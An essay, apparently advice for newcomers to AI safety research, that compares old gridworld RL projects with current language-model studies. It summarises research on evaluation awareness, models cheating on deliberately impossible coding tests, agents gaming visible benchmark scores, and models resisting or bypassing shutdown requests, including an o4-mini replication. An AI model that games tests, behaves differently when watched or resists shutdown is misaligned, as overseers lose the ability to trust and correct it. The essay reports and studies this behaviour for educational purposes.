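Ziegler found the results a little disappointing. Adversarial training made the classifier better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but did not measurably improve its reliability on ordinary text. For a newcomer, the more interesting point is that the project had little in common with Atari work. It used prompts, repeated sampling, human labels and a fine-tuned classifier. Ziegler's 2018 preparation covered none of these, yet he was leading the work four years later.

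One case proves little, though. Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT, and he learned about language models at OpenAI from working with colleagues who were building them. It is impossible to tell how much he owed to six weeks of practice and how much to years in that job. In 2018, few of his competitors would have had much experience with language models either, so lacking it put him at little disadvantage. An applicant today competes with people who have it. Podcast hosts are also unlikely to interview someone who spent six weeks on DQN and got no offer.

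### Questions they would have missed

The older suggestions also gave newcomers little reason to study what happens inside a neural network. Tabular Q-learning has no network to interpret, only a table in which every entry has a known meaning. Deep RL uses a network, and the maze study showed that researchers could learn a lot from interpreting one, but the 2018 guides mostly focused on getting the network to work.

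Oversight is a more serious omission. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler divides alignment into two problems: giving a system a good training signal when its actions are hard to judge, and making sure it almost never fails when a single failure could be catastrophic. His interviewer gives the example of a company that trains a robot to be its chief executive. The board can't make the robot's decisions itself or be sure which of them will raise long-run profits.

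It is hard to use a gridworld to study whether anyone could write down the right answer, because the designer has already done so in R\*, the hidden score. The newcomer studies what happens when the agent can't see that answer. Reproducing deep RL from human preferences, as Rahtz did, comes closer because the reward depends on people's judgements, but a person can still see whether a simulated robot has done a backflip.

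The case for the older projects is stronger for the problems they taught than for their methods. Several of the 2017 problems have returned in language models, and someone who had worked through the gridworlds would recognise them. Each problem has changed, though, in ways that matter to anyone hoping to reuse what they learned.

### The absent supervisor and evaluation awareness

In the absent supervisor gridworld, the agent takes a forbidden shortcut when nobody is there to penalise it. A similar worry for language models is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

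In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, where one prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the average activation for the evaluator prompts from the average for the user prompts to get a direction, using the same arithmetic as for the happiness vector. They then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along this direction.

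At the best layer of every model, a real user's message scored higher than a question from an honesty test at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models rarely mentioned being tested, and a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Prompts whose activations looked most like those of a test were hardly more likely to produce remarks about being tested, although pushing the activations towards the evaluator side did make these remarks more common.

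The 2017 experiment was more direct, because the agent could gain by noticing the supervisor, and Leike and colleagues could watch it take the shortcut. Heidari and colleagues measured whether models could tell tests from ordinary use and whether they mentioned it, which is different from whether they behave worse when untested. Real messages and test questions also differ in style and subject, so the direction may represent more than awareness, although the 16 pairs were designed to limit this. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the 2017 experiment, since it found that suppressing awareness made misaligned behaviour more common.

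The open models' silence about being tested may not be typical either. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested.

### Reward gaming and cheating on code tests

In the tomato environment, the agent puts a bucket over its head so that dry tomatoes look watered. A coding model can do something similar by making the tests pass without writing a correct program.

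*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with coding tasks that have no honest solution. It takes existing tasks and changes their tests to contradict the description. If the description asks for a function that adds two numbers, for example, a changed test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails, so a model that passes must have cheated. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

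The rate of cheating depends heavily on the set-up. *EvilGenie* (2025), which describes another benchmark for the same behaviour, cites figures from ImpossibleBench of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the models worked with a full scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and edit files. Quoting only "frontier models frequently cheat" or only "GPT-5 cheats 0% of the time" would be misleading.

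The benchmark also needs checking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when RL rewards a language model's misbehaviour, uses ImpossibleBench to measure cheating. The study first removed 54 of the 348 tasks in one part of the benchmark and 66 of the 348 in another because their changed test files were broken, and some wouldn't compile. If a model cheats on 20% of the 294 working tasks in the first part and can't pass any of the broken ones, including the broken tasks would lower the measured rate to 17%.

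The tomato agent differs from the coding models in ImpossibleBench in two ways. Nobody told it what the designers wanted, and it learned to wear the bucket during the experiment because doing so earned reward. The coding models had explicit instructions not to modify the tests, and the benchmark doesn't train them. Whatever made them cheat happened earlier, probably in training, where an outsider can't observe it.

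It is also not always clear what counts as cheating. *EvilGenie* points out that in many of the reported cases, the model corrects a test that was wrong. This breaks the instructions, but a programmer might welcome it, whereas the bucket trick helps no one. *EvilGenie* also reports some cheating on problems that the model could have solved honestly. This is closer to the boat in the 2017 gridworld, which could have finished the race.

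### The off switch and requests to stop

The off-switch board has the most direct successor, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). It takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at a chosen point, inserts a request to stop, and tests what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its operator.

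They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of developers' real sessions. Models differed most on the command-line tasks. The table also shows the results without the signature check, and how often each model obeyed a fake request hidden in a file or query result it read while working.

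| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

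The last column has no counterpart in the 2017 gridworld, where the off switch is always genuine, so the agent should always leave it alone. A language-model agent reads text from many sources, and it would be easy to sabotage if it stopped whenever any of that text included a request to stop. Gemini rarely ignored a real request but also stopped for most of the fake ones. Some of the refusals in the middle column may therefore have been reasonable caution, although the models usually kept working without objecting.

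The motives are also less clear with language models. On the gridworld, a few lines of arithmetic show how much the agent gains by pressing the button. For language models, Biyani and colleagues had to classify the reasons the models gave, and they warn that these don't establish the real motive. On the first set of coding tasks, about half of the non-compliant answers included no reason. Others suggested a misunderstanding. When Kimi was told in one request that the token budget was nearly gone and that it should stop, it treated the request as a reason to hurry and finish the fix.

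An earlier study, Schlatter and colleagues' *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), found much higher rates. Models were given a series of maths problems and warned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told to leave it alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers a more sceptical reading, in which the results for twelve of the models, a majority, could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A few models resisted very often and most did not, so the data fit both readings.

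This study has already led to a starter project. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot repeated the test on OpenAI's o4-mini, using the published code and Inspect. The model bypassed the shutdown in 15 of 100 runs. The participant then followed Google DeepMind's suggestion and rewrote the prompts to make clear that the shutdown took priority, after which the rate fell to 0 in 100.

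The published rate for o4-mini was 23.4%, from 1,000 runs. The participant thought a sample of 100 could explain the gap, but the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, slightly more than chance would usually produce, so something in the set-up may have changed. The result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The main finding still holds, because a drop from 15 to 0 is far too large to be luck.

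Someone who had trained agents on the off-switch board would have understood the question immediately. But o4-mini behaved as it did because of how its instructions were worded, and the board has no instructions.

### What programmes and employers ask for

Applications for training programmes show fairly clearly what a newcomer should be able to do. In MATS, a mentoring programme, participants work full-time on a research paper for several months. Many applicants to Nanda's part of it are completely new to interpretability and spend a weekend on a small project for their application. The 2019 newcomer's PPO code would show that they could program, but it would help little with a task that requires activations from a language model.

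People on such programmes also do research on language models. Examples are ShutdownMod, whose first author was at MATS, and a large study of automated research, described below, whose first author was in the Anthropic Fellows Program. BlueDot's sprint gave participants only a week, and the shutdown replication needed nothing more complicated than Docker, Inspect and access to a model.

RL is a smaller part of the teaching, but it hasn't disappeared. ARENA still has a chapter on it, which starts with simple environments, covers DQN and PPO, and ends with training a language model on human feedback rather than an agent on Breakout. Most of the algorithms that Ziegler copied in 2018 would look familiar there, but newcomers now meet them in one part of a course that also covers transformers and evaluations.

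80,000 Hours wrote in its introduction to an interview with Nanda that he had mentored about 50 people, and it thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. When strangers write to him, he is often more interested in a useful contribution to an open-source library or a paper than in which lab they belong to. This suggests that a good project can still make up for a lack of credentials. But he chose the people he mentored from many more applicants, so their success is weak evidence of what a weekend project does for everyone else.

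All of this comes from programmes and mentors who specialise in language models, so it isn't surprising that they ask for language-model skills. A systematic count of job adverts would better show how many employers still want RL, and there is a good technical reason to think some do.

### Why reinforcement learning is useful again

By 2025, the leading language models were all reasoning models, trained with RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. The reward often comes from tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. A researcher needs to understand how this training works to understand why such a model behaves as it does.

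One common method has the model attempt the same problem several times. If attempt i earns a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of all the attempts

Suppose a model attempts a coding problem eight times, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that passes the tests and 0 to the rest. If two pass, the average is 0.25. The two passing attempts have an advantage of 0.75 each, and the other six have −0.25. Training makes the text of the passing attempts a little more likely and the text of the others a little less likely. This is the same idea as in A2C and PPO, with the group's average in place of the critic. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)

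If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so task difficulty matters a lot.

Now suppose that the problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but in one of its eight attempts it looks up the expected outputs and copies them into its program. That attempt passes and gets an advantage of 0.875, while the seven honest failures get −0.125 each. Training therefore reinforces the cheating and discourages the honest attempts. Anyone who has watched a simulated boat go back and forth over one tile will recognise the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* examines how rewarding misbehaviour in this way affects the rest of a model's character.

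Two parts of the older curriculum have therefore become more useful: policy gradients, including how advantages work and why PPO limits each update, and reward design, including the habit of asking what else would earn the same score. Atari practice matters less, because DQN estimates values for only a handful of joystick moves and much of the work Rahtz described was in processing images. An Atari agent also has to find its first reward by playing more or less at random, while a language model that already solves two problems out of eight earns rewards it can learn from at the start of training.

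A newcomer can try this by using LoRA to train a small open-weight model on arithmetic, with a deliberately careless checker that rewards any reply containing the right number. The model may learn to do the arithmetic or to list numbers until one is right. A stricter checker that is never used in training would serve as R\*, and the gap between the two checkers' scores would show which had happened.

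### Coding agents and the value of writing it yourself

People who followed the older guides mainly learned to implement papers. Coding agents can now do much of that work, which affects both newcomers in the comparison.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of API credit, and money for graphics processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

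The agents did all the engineering without human help, but reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and considered both clear rejections. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings, though the tests were too weak to support them. When automated reviewers pointed out problems with the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Neither project spent half of its API budget.

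Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in almost the same ways.

Agents did much better on problems with a fixed score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and got a score, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The models had two to seven billion parameters, so a single attempt was roughly the size of a starter project.

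The best method reduced all ten failures. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one problem, and together they covered seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues rightly say that this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150. The scoring was also harsh on single attempts because it used a geometric mean, so an idea that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. But the difference in cost still matters. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each in API fees cost $960, excluding graphics processors.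 The human researchers received $150 an hour, so one eight-hour idea cost $1,200.

The study's design will look familiar to anyone who has used the 2017 gridworlds. The agents tried to raise benchmark scores they could see, while a hidden benchmark measured whether the improvement was real. Some agents also tried to game the visible scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules.

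The two studies suggest that implementing a known method on a small model is no longer a scarce skill, but judging whether the result means anything still is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. If so, the field will need people who can find such errors, which is hard for someone who has never written the kind of code they are checking.

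In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda says that people who aren't using language models to write code are making a mistake, unless they are coding to learn. In that case, he advises beginners to write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand it. If only the result matters, an agent can write the whole program. By this rule, the 2025 newcomer should write the small transformer by hand but could let an agent build the page that displays the sycophancy results.

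He gave this advice before the 2026 studies, when he thought language models were good at junior-level work and poor at expert work. That was encouraging for people who wanted help learning, but less so for people hoping to be hired for junior-level work. In 2018, a repository containing a correct PPO implementation was good evidence of skill because a person had to write the code. Now it may show only that someone asked a language model for it. A newcomer can provide some of the missing evidence by explaining the choices behind the work, such as why they picked a control or what made them distrust the first result.

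### Is a toy RL project still worth doing?

The best argument for a toy project is that the newcomer can know the right answer. On the box board, they can calculate the highest possible score and see whether the agent reaches it. None of the language-model tests above has such a clear right answer. Biyani and colleagues needed rules for deciding what counted as refusing to stop, and the users of ImpossibleBench had to throw out tasks with broken tests.

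The newcomer also controls the whole experiment. They can reduce the penalty on the absent supervisor board from 30 points to 5, or make the supervisor appear in only a tenth of the runs, and retrain the agent in minutes. Nobody outside an AI company can change a leading language model's training this way. A small table of Q-values also costs almost nothing to train, and it can't be withdrawn halfway through the project, as a model offered through an API can.

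The argument against the gridworld is that its control makes the answer predictable. If the shortcut saves two steps, it is worth taking under any penalty of less than two points, which a person can work out without writing code. The BlueDot participant spent a week on the same subject as the off-switch board and learned something about o4-mini that nobody could have calculated in advance. They also learned to use Inspect, which several employers use. In a week on the gridworld, they would most likely have reproduced a 2017 result with code that an agent could now write.

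For someone who wants to understand RL, spending 10 or 20 hours on a hand-written gridworld still seems worthwhile, but 200 hours would be much harder to justify. It also helps to connect the gridworld to a language model, as a 2026 paper did by describing five of the original boards to an agent in words. A newcomer could do this with the off-switch board, keeping the hidden score from the original code. They could then add one sentence to the description saying that the switch belongs to the agent's operator, and count how often the agent still presses the button.
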